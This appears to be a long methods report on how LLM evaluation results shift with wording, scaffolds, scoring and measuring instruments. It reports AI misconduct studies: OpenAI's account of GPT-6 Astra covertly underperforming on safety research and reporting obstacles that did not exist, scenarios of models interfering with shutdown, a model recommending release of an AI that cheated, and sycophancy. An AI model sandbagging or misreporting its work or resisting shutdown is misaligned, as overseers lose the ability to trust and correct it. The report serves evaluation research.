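To get the variances, score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares over $N$ questions. The total variance of the scores is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and it splits into two parts:

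$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between questions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within questions}}.$$

The first part equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and the second equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$. Adding them cancels the average of $p_i^2$ and leaves the total, $\bar p - \bar p^2$. Model A has $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, so every $p_i(1-p_i)$ is zero. Model B has $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, so neither question differs from the average.

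Romanou and colleagues add up the within-question part and the total across the benchmarks, then divide the first sum by the second to get a model's *brittleness score*. The score was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones.

These shares are easier to interpret as disagreements. If a tester draws two wordings of question $i$ at random, the model gets one right and the other wrong with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the average chance of a disagreement is twice the within-question variance. On a benchmark where a model scores 80%, the total variance is 0.16. A brittleness score of a quarter then means that results on two random wordings disagree 8% of the time, and a score of a half means 16%. At 98% accuracy, a score of a half means only about 2%. Readers therefore need the accuracy as well, because a model can have a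 high brittleness score even when very few answers change.

The score also depends on the perturbations used, and the researchers acknowledge that a harsher set would raise it for every model. It is based only on whether each answer is right, so it doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another.

On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance lay within questions. Romanou and colleagues take this to mean that many models are now similarly competent on these benchmarks and differ mainly in robustness. The score doesn't show this, because it describes how each model's own answers vary, not how models differ from one another. Guessing could also explain the result, at least for the smaller models on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. A model that guesses among four options has the same 25% chance of being right on every question, so all of its variance falls within questions.

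### Why one run gives an upper bound

Random guessing can also look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose Model C gives the right answer half the time, at random, whatever the question or wording. A tester who runs each of the four wordings once will see about two right answers per question, much like Model B, even though the wording makes no difference to Model C.

Repeated runs would tell them apart. Over 20 runs of each wording, Model B gets two wordings right every time and the other two wrong every time, while Model C gets about ten right in every wording. In symbols, let $q_{ij}$ be the probability of a right answer to question $i$ in wording $j$, so that $p_i$ is now the average of $q_{ij}$ over the wordings. The total variance then has three parts:

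$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{questions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{wordings}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{ij}\big[q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{repeated runs}}.$$

For Model B the second part is 0.25 and the third is zero, and for Model C these values are swapped. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could estimate only the sum of the two parts. Neither part can be negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the effect of the wording. They assume that chance contributed little, and they ran Claude at temperature 0, but identical runs can differ even then. *Position* (2025), a paper on basing evaluations on a theory of capability, uses a better design for separating the two parts. It samples each question 20 times in both the original benchmark and 20 perturbed versions, so the effect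 of the perturbations can be compared with the variation between identical runs.

The bound applies only to the 15 perturbations in the suite. Real users may write prompts that do more damage than any of them.

### Does a larger model help?

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether larger models are less sensitive to wording, using ten small models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, with several versions of the prompt, and measured the gap between the model's best and worst accuracy over four versions.

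The audit found no clear relationship between a model's size and its gap. On a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 points for a Qwen model with 3.1 billion parameters, 8.4 for Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion and 50 for Mistral with 7.2 billion. Across the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between size and gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate effect.

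The gaps also reflect more than wording. One version of the prompt included three worked examples, which give a model extra information. Another ended with "The answer is:" and had no instruction, which may leave the task unclear.

Larger models do seem steadier when the range of sizes is wider. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally gave steadier answers to paraphrased questions. In Brittlebench, the average drop over the four families was 4.6 points for the Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters, 6.6 for the 8-billion model and 3.6 for the 32-billion model. The 8-billion model did worst because padding lowered its score by 16.5 points. Robustness doesn't always rise with size, so a buyer who chooses a larger model for its robustness should still test it.

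### Changes in model rankings

The figure of 63% covers the six open models only. It counts a ranking as changed even if just two neighbouring models swap places, so it says little about how far the models moved. Romanou and colleagues also report the Spearman rank correlation between the rankings before and after each perturbation. If $d_k$ is the number of places that model $k$ moves, then for six models

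$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_k d_k^2}{35}.$$

In a ranking of six models, swapping two neighbours gives $\rho = 0.94$. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth gives 0.83. Typing errors changed the rankings about that much, with an average $\rho$ of 0.82. Changes to spaces around punctuation had the smallest effect (0.91), and changes to line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67) had the largest. Rankings were mostly more stable when the prompt included worked examples.

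*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rankings stay relatively stable when questions are paraphrased, but it uses a looser standard than Brittlebench. It covers 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs of models that change order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But 34 models form 561 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs changed order, which counts as a changed ranking by Brittlebench's standard.

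The models Lunardi and colleagues tested were also easy to rank, since their average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%. Rankings are much less stable when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under several versions of the prompt. The prompt's typical effect on a model's overall score was only 14% of the difference between the best and worst models, but some models moved by up to seven places because many in the middle of the ranking had similar scores.

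A bank choosing between two assistants should therefore look at the gap between their scores rather than their ranks in a long list. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5 by an average of 4.7 points on the unaltered multiple-choice questions. It stayed ahead under all 15 perturbations, but its lead ranged from 2.7 points with extra spaces to 10 points with one kind of paraphrase. A model only two points behind Claude on the original questions might well have overtaken it under some perturbations.

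### How much comes from scoring?

Hua and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the template around them. They wrote 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in how the answer was requested. They used these to test four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks.

They then scored the results in two ways. The older, more rigid method used only the probabilities that the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. For free answers about stories, it counted shared words, so "Fifty years" would get only half marks if the reference answer was "50 years". The other method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the written answer matched the reference.

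How much accuracy varied between templates depended heavily on the scoring method. On ARC, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings were also more stable with the model judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models.

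| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A model judge isn't always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, as high as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to changes in prompt template than people had believed. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for rankings, since a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA means the order of the models still changes considerably between templates. They report correlations above 0.89 on these benchmarks for all seven models, but this is partly because they added three commercial models, at least some of which are much stronger than the small models and so easy to rank above them.

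Karmakar and Chatterjee found an even clearer scoring failure when one of their prompts asked five models to reason step by step before answering. The scorer looked for the answer at the start of the response, but many responses began with a word like "Looking" or "First", so it marked them wrong. Average accuracy on ARC fell from 80% to 14%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers searched the same responses for the final answer, they recovered about 94% of the lost accuracy.

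The paper's own ranking of robust models may contain a similar error. The largest gap on the film reviews was 91.6 points, for a DeepSeek model trained to reason. Its worst accuracy was therefore at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. A confused model would not do that badly, so the scorer more likely failed to find its answers.

Something similar probably inflated Brittlebench's largest drops. Its scorer counts an answer only if the model puts it inside a special tag. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9%, about what guessing would give. When the prompt also contained worked examples, it scored 10.7%, far below guessing, so many of its answers were probably missing or outside the tag. If the bank's software depends on the tag, leaving it out is a real failure, but it doesn't show that the model no longer understood the question.

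The mathematics results raise the same suspicion. In Brittlebench, Qwen 3 32B scores 65% on unaltered GSM8K questions and 20% when padding is added. Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for a model of the same name and size on a sample of unaltered GSM8K questions. The prompts and settings differed, but the 29-point gap suggests that Brittlebench's scorer missed many correct answers even without padding.

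### What scoring can't explain

Word-level changes still lowered accuracy when Romanou and colleagues excluded every question where they couldn't extract an answer. In this separate test, typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%. When Claude wrote out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, so reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.4 points. In the main results, the same three perturbations lowered Claude's accuracy by 5.1 points on average. Unreadable answers may account for some of the difference between the two tests, but so may the weighting, because the main results count small benchmarks as much as large ones.

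Rigid answer matching can't explain the results for code either, because the scorer runs each program. Word-level changes cut the success rate of Qwen 3 32B from 37% to 1% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 48% to 2%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" where they needed "number", so the programs would not run. But few programmers would give a model a prompt with random spaces inside words, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

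Hua and colleagues did not test typing errors or reworded questions, so their experiments can't rule out that either changes results. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) also limits their argument about formats. It compares seven models on questions about images in 48 formats and finds that the models' rankings vary substantially between formats, and that failures to follow instructions do not explain the variation.

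Scoring also can't explain all the changes in individual answers that leave the average steady. Hua and colleagues had three people label answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. For about a quarter of the questions, then, a person reading the answers would mark the model right under one template and wrong under another, though the researchers present the result as evidence that templates matter little.

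Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions that called for free-form answers. Each paraphrase had to pass two automatic checks of its meaning, and people agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample asked exactly the same thing. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. GPT-4.1, for example, answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in the original wording, and 38.4% when the researchers took its most common result across wordings. Yet on 13.9% of the questions, its result for the original wording differed from its most common result, counting "not attempted" as a separate result. The highest rate for any model was 23%.

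Changes in both directions cancelled out, as they did between Singh's two compressed models. The researchers chose settings meant to remove randomness, but they did not rerun the same wording, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rewrote a judge's instructions in five ways and used each version to compare four models. When the judge had to decide whether answers about a passage were correct, 43.3% of the models' rankings changed from one version to another, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Each comparison used only 100 examples, so small differences between the models could produce some of these changes. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results with a second judge on ARC, but they did not reword the judge's instructions.

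Quality scores for open-ended responses vary as well. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to score one model's responses to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less across versions. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because scores near the maximum of 100 have little room to vary. Some of the rewrites also added ambiguity or unrelated text, so the variation doesn't come from wording alone.

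A model's conduct may change less under paraphrase than the correctness of its answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models to make choices such as which to bring in from the rain first, a dog wearing a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour. The researchers paraphrased 262 such prompts and ran each paraphrase four times on each of four models. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog, or its equivalent, first. This doesn't prove that the behaviour stayed within a given tolerance, but with more than 1,000 responses per model, an average shift of 20 percentage points in either direction would have been hard to miss.

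## How much does safety-relevant conduct depend on circumstances?

Rewording a request may change a model's conduct less than changing its situation does. In their workplace scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that rewording the user's instructions had practically no effect on how often models misbehaved. They found a large effect when they changed how serious an incident had to be before the model should report it. A sensible employee would also respond to a different reporting threshold, so a change in conduct isn't always a fault.

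### What makes misconduct more likely

Six of the study's 12 factors should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and the company's, a threat to the AI, human review of its actions, the chance that misconduct would succeed, and the privacy of its reasoning. The researchers call these factors *strategic*. The non-strategic factors include instructions about misconduct and independence, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

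The four factors with the largest effects were two strategic ones (the stated goal and the conflict of goals), instructions to avoid acting against people's wishes, and instructions to act independently or consult people. When a stated goal or a conflict of goals clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased misconduct in 92% of cases. Whether misconduct would succeed made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that models respond more to prominent themes in the text than to consequences. But a conflict of goals often filled several paragraphs, while the clues about success were subtler, so the models may have missed them.

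To see how much the strategic factors explain, the researchers fitted their formula with only those factors, with only the non-strategic ones, with all 12 and with none. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the improvement in fit that the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all 12 bring over the version with none. The strategic share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A + (C - B)}{C},$$

which averages what the strategic factors add on their own ($A$) and what they add once the others are in the formula ($C - B$). If $A$ were 60, $B$ 50 and $C$ 100, the share would be 55%.

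For the 17 models with enough data, the share averaged slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. The researchers say it is unclear whether half is a lot. The share also depends on which factors they chose and how strongly they built each one into the text, so it is a better measure of these scenarios than of the models.

### Comparing changes instead of rates

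The judge found misconduct in 21% of all responses, but we can learn little about any one model from this figure. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the 11 scenarios, but it did so in 30% of its responses in the eleventh, where a model has to flag a wrong automated decision while compiling a review. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama 3.3 70B recommended releasing an AI that had cheated in its tests. Many models often failed to read all the transcripts in that scenario, so a high rate there may be due to carelessness rather than a tendency to hide cheating.

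Järviniemi and colleagues study how the rate of a behaviour changes when one feature of the scenario changes. A model that resists shutdown in a scenario tuned to elicit resistance may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the tuned text may be able to push it into almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown helps researchers tell these explanations apart, as long as they have avoided circular analysis.

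Suppose a newly trained model interferes with its shutdown less often than an older one. It may have a weaker tendency to protect itself, or it may interfere less with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different conduct when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. The researchers suggest comparing how often a model interferes when this would change the outcome and when it would not. A tendency towards self-protection should make these rates differ, while a general reluctance to interfere should not.

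This is a good argument for using comparisons to find causes. Comparisons can't replace rates in a decision about release, for the same reason that an odds ratio can't. They also require some misconduct to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 showed none in nine of the 11 scenarios, so those scenarios provide almost no evidence about what influences its conduct.

### The procurement email

Even a clean comparison can mislead if the judge's definition of misconduct is too broad. In one scenario, a director asks the AI to email a colleague to object to a purchase of computer chips before the order goes out. The judge counts not sending the email as misconduct. Opus 4.5 failed to send it in 14% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 53% and Haiku 4.5 in 59%, and almost all of these failures occurred when the scenario included a conflict of goals.

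The explanation may be harmless, because the models often asked the director for clarification first. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to put business results first and be wary of harming the company. It reasoned that the email could cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and considered raising this with the director instead of sending the email. A careful human assistant might have done the same, although the director was busy and the decision was urgent.

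Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their analysis without this scenario and three others where the misconduct was debatable. Stated goals and conflicts of goals then had much smaller effects on the more capable half of the models. The study's most consistent trend, that more capable models react more strongly to a conflict of goals, therefore depends heavily on a scenario in which asking first may have been the right thing to do.

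The 11 scenarios are also variations on only six basic ones. The researchers found it hard to invent situations in which all 12 factors made sense, and they say having so few distinct situations greatly limits the strength of their evidence.

### When a scaffold splits the question

Scaffolds change a model's situation differently, because they can alter the model's input. Gringras tested six models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first with direct requests and then in three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, refusals, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe.

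The average safety score was 75.9% for direct requests. It fell by 0.8 points when a second copy of the model criticised the answers, as much as in the reasoning-and-acting scaffold described earlier and also within the study's tolerance. A *map-reduce* scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points. It works in three steps:

1. The model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. It answers each sub-question in a separate call that doesn't contain the original question.
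3. A final call receives these answers, together with the original question, and chooses a final answer.

Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but the scaffold rarely included the answer options in its sub-question calls. In a sample of 150 runs, the options appeared in 75 of the original inputs but in only 8 of the 423 sub-question calls. Gringras then added the options to every sub-question for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 of these safely when asked directly, 157 in the scaffold, and 186 in the scaffold with the options restored. Three other models regained between 40% and 66% of their losses, while Llama 4 Maverick regained nothing. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so this instruction may account for some of the recovery.

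The bank's scaffold could drop more than answer options. If it split a caller's message into "look up the balance" and "work out whether it covers the deposit", the model call for the lookup might not include the fact that the caller was unverified. An assistant that refuses reliably when it sees the whole conversation could then leak the balance.

The drop of 7.3 points also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Under map-reduce, scores fell by 19.3 points for misconceptions and about eight for bias, barely changed for sycophancy, and rose by 8.4 for refusals. Part of that rise came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, an improvement, but Llama 4 also refused 83.2% of harmful requests, down from 94.4%.

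The critic scaffold's small average effect hides a similar trade-off. Some questions in the bias benchmark describe two people without enough information to tell which one did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Others give the information needed to answer. With a critic looking for bias, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the first kind and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the second. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and varied only how strictly the instructions demanded a check for bias. The strictest version lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Describing only a scaffold's structure therefore leaves out the wording of its internal instructions, which can greatly affect accuracy.

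### Opposite changes on the same questions

The average change in sycophancy under map-reduce was only 0.4 points, but two models changed by much more, in opposite directions. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that did not simply agree with the user. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro because a different model had answered its sycophancy questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
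|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Each model answered about 500 questions in each condition, so chance is unlikely to explain the two large changes. The scaffold also made the models' scores more alike. Without it, they ranged from 11.0% to 49.0%, but with it, four of the five models scored between 29.8% and 33.4%. A buyer who chose Opus over Llama 4 for its resistance to flattery would lose almost all of that advantage by using this scaffold.

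Gringras offers a possible explanation. Each question describes the user, and some models copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did so for 50.4% of the questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. Across the five models, answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 60.3% when they didn't. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and models may copy such details mainly when a question already invites agreement.

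Because these changes go in opposite directions, a small average effect can't justify testing without the scaffold. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% reflects only each scaffold's average effect, in which Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain largely cancel out.

### Multiple choice or free text

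Gringras also gave five models 220 questions both with and without answer options. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers. The last two rows are controls that test knowledge instead of safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
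| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the safety benchmarks differed by roughly 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and free-text formats. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free text, so the difference combines the effects of format and scoring. Uniform leniency by the judge couldn't explain both the gain on sycophancy and the loss on general knowledge, but the judge may have been lenient on one benchmark and strict on another because each had its own grading instructions.

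The format also seemed to change which model was least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form with 57.1%, and Opus led in free text with 75.0%. But this comparison used only 70 questions. On the main study's 500 questions, Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form too, so the choice of questions may matter as much as the format.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models studied, also helped build the testing software. Without its results, the average drop under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on including that model.

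### Five ways to ask about preferences

Researchers who study AI welfare ask models what they prefer, for example whether they would accept losing their memory between conversations. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested how much the answers depend on the *instrument*, meaning the way of asking and the rule for scoring the answers. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and human oversight, using five instruments, five times each.

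In one test, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it is asked to predict which it will choose. Two more tests let the model collect points that come with a penalty, and measure how large the penalty must be before the model stops. One of these describes the penalty in numbers and the other in words. In the last test, the model is asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

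Suppose model A rates human oversight one point above losing its memory, and model B rates it one point below. If every instrument gives these ratings, the difference between the models doesn't depend on the instrument. If a second instrument reverses the order for both models, they differ under each instrument but not on average, and all the variation that distinguishes them comes from the combination of model, instrument and outcome.

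Hung estimated that, in the real scores, differences between models that held across instruments had a variance of 0.0279, and differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, or 87.6% of the two combined. Because the instruments differ in precision, some dependence on the instrument would appear even if every model's preferences were fixed. But in 200 simulated studies with fixed preferences, the instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

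Scores agreed only between similar instruments. Averaged over all eight models, the correlation was 0.99 between choices and predicted choices, and 0.86 between the two points games. It was 0.01 between choices and the numerical points game, and −0.29 between choices and the verbal game. However, Hung had to write part of the verbal game and acknowledges that scoring it backwards by mistake could produce a negative result.

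The 87.6% covers only five of the eight models, because the analysis of variance needs a score in every cell. Hung had to drop Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a model built from Llama. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests, and whenever it gave a usable exchange rate, the rate was exactly zero. Hermes often ran past the length limit. Refusing is also a form of conduct, and it varies with the instrument. In the verbal points game, 92.3% of answers were usable, compared with 71.9% for exchange rates. The 87.6% leaves out much of that variation, and including it could raise or lower the figure.

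### The generalisability coefficient

A *generalisability coefficient* is the share of observed variance that reflects the thing measured and would survive a change of measuring conditions. It runs from 0 to 1. For Hung's design, let $\sigma^2_{mo}$ be the variance of the differences between models that hold across instruments, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ the variance of those that change with the instrument, and $\sigma^2_e$ the variance between repeats. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, the coefficient is

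$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mio}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_r}}.$$

Averaging over more instruments shrinks both kinds of unwanted variance, while averaging over more repeats shrinks only the last. The variance between repeats was 0.3279, so one instrument used once gives

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279} \approx 0.05.$$

With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

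$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131} \approx 0.35.$$

Doubling the repeats would raise the coefficient only to 0.38, but doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. With a single instrument, no number of repeats would raise it above 0.12. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

These coefficients describe differences between models, which are harder to measure than one model's preferences. The variance of the preferences that models shared was 0.1883, more than six times that of the stable differences. To measure how one model orders the outcomes, we include this shared variance in the numerator. The denominator must then also include the variance from instruments shifting outcomes for all models alike, which was 0.3124. The coefficient becomes about 0.65 with five instruments and five repeats, and about 0.21 with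 one of each. A single instrument is therefore still a poor guide to a model's preferences, but a better guide to them than to differences between models, for which the coefficient was 0.05.

The coefficient also varies a lot between outcomes. It is 0.89 for human oversight, so the models' differences on that question would probably remain if the instrument changed. It is zero for deleting a model's weights, reducing its computing power, losing its memory and leaving a distressing conversation. Zero means that the five instruments detected no stable difference between models, not that the models are indifferent to these outcomes.

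Gringras calculated a similar coefficient for a single safety score that combines the four benchmarks. The estimate is 0.25, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score might be useless or quite dependable.

### The same code under two descriptions

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports a test that changed only how a task was described. OpenAI ran the test after staff complained that GPT-6 Astra, when used for safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, the researchers gave the same code different names, comments and documents, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. They then counted how many items on a hidden marking scheme the model completed.

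Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Open refusals explain little of Astra's gap, which was still five points without them. The gap was 4.7 points after the researchers also removed runs in which Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to withhold help, and 0.75 points after they removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt.

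The gap is closely associated with ethical doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it. Removing the runs with doubts may leave different kinds of task in the two groups, and the remaining tasks might have shown little difference anyway. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. The gap grew by half when they told Astra to be careful. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's Marcus Williams sees no evidence of a strategy. Williams thinks the model may treat these tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly.

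OpenAI also searched records of its employees' ordinary requests. Astra's reasoning showed ethical doubts in 7.9% of cases for safety research and 2.9% for capabilities research. It showed a decision to give less help without saying so in 0.25% and 0.11% of cases, respectively. These comparisons are weaker than the matched test because the work differed, and safety researchers more often ask for things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor.

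### Telling the explanations apart

A shift in a measured rate may come from an unstable model, an invalid instrument, a reasonable response to a different situation, or some combination of these. The bank may not need to know the cause before deciding on a release, because if the complete system leaks more often in a certain scaffold, customers are exposed whatever the reason. But it needs to know the cause to fix the problem or predict how the system would behave in a different scaffold.

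The measurement is the easiest thing to check. If a blind check of the stored responses finds the same conduct in both conditions, the judge produced the shift. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. The most useful next step on the gap between multiple choice and free text would be for people to mark a sample of both formats by the same standard.

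An instrument can also be invalid because its results depend more on its wording than on what it should measure. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) told 13 small open models to answer personality questionnaires as one of five people. They also used five equivalent versions each of the person's description, the task instructions, the questions and the answer symbols, such as numbers or letters. If a questionnaire is valid, the answers should vary mainly with the person. For many questions, the equivalent versions together explained more of the variation than the person did.

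The models had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, and the descriptions may have included too little about personality, so the result may not carry over to larger models. But the design would suit Hung's question. Hung used only one wording of each instrument, so differences in wording may explain some of the apparent difference between instruments. If results differed as much between two wordings of one instrument as they do between two instruments, we could learn little about instruments in particular from the 87.6%.

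Instability is the better explanation if conduct changes with something irrelevant and several sound instruments detect the change. The closest case in the work of Järviniemi and colleagues is the addition of irrelevant material, which raised misconduct in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. This case is unclear, though, because in some scenarios the added material was more emails to sort or alerts to review. A model that overlooks an important email among 16 may be overloaded, and it might do no worse if the same amount of text were in a document it didn't have to process.

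To show that a change is reasonable, testers need to write a directional test before seeing the results, because they could otherwise justify almost any result. They should also separate asking from refusing. In the procurement scenario, the director could reply "yes, send it" whenever the AI asks for confirmation. An assistant that was only being careful would then send the email, while one avoiding the task would find another reason not to.

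OpenAI's result needs a different test, because it is unclear whether Astra reacts to safety research as such or to anything that looks dangerous. It could be reasonable for Astra to decline to train a model to evade monitors, but not to hide that decision, because the researchers may conclude that their method doesn't work. OpenAI could give Astra harmless-looking and dangerous-looking tasks, and describe each as safety research in some runs and capabilities research in others. If excessive caution is the cause, Astra should do less on the dangerous-looking tasks even when they are described as capabilities research, and the gap between the two descriptions should almost disappear on harmless tasks, such as writing documentation for a monitor. It would be more worrying if the gap remained on the harmless tasks.

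## What does an attack-success curve show?

In the studies described so far, researchers mostly chose conditions from a list or drew them at random. An attacker who wants the bank's assistant to reveal another person's balance will instead try one approach, read the reply and try another, perhaps for hours. An assistant can have a very low failure rate with ordinary callers and still reveal the balance to the attacker, who needs only one approach that works.

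For ordinary callers, the bank needs the average failure rate over the conditions they bring about. For the persistent caller, it needs the worst rate. If $J$ is the part of $I$ that testers have searched, then

$$\max_{i \in J} r_b(i) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I} r_b(i).$$

If a search finds a condition with a 20% failure rate, the worst failure rate across conditions is at least 20%. Failing to find such a condition does not set an upper limit on the worst rate.

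An *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts, or of goals attempted, that a judge counts as successful. An *attack-success curve* shows how the share of goals achieved rises with the number of attempts allowed per goal.

### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose each attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the chance of at least one success, and its average over $N$ requests, are

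$$S_i(k) = 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(k).$$

The table gives $S(k)$ for three invented sets of requests, all with an average success rate of 1% on one attempt.

| Attempts | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have 2%, half have none | One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
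| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

A one-attempt success rate of 1% is therefore compatible with almost any rate at 1,000 attempts. For a given one-attempt average, the curve is highest when every request has the same chance of success. If two requests have equal chances, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount reduces the average success rate for two or more attempts, because extra attempts add little to a request that was already likely to succeed.

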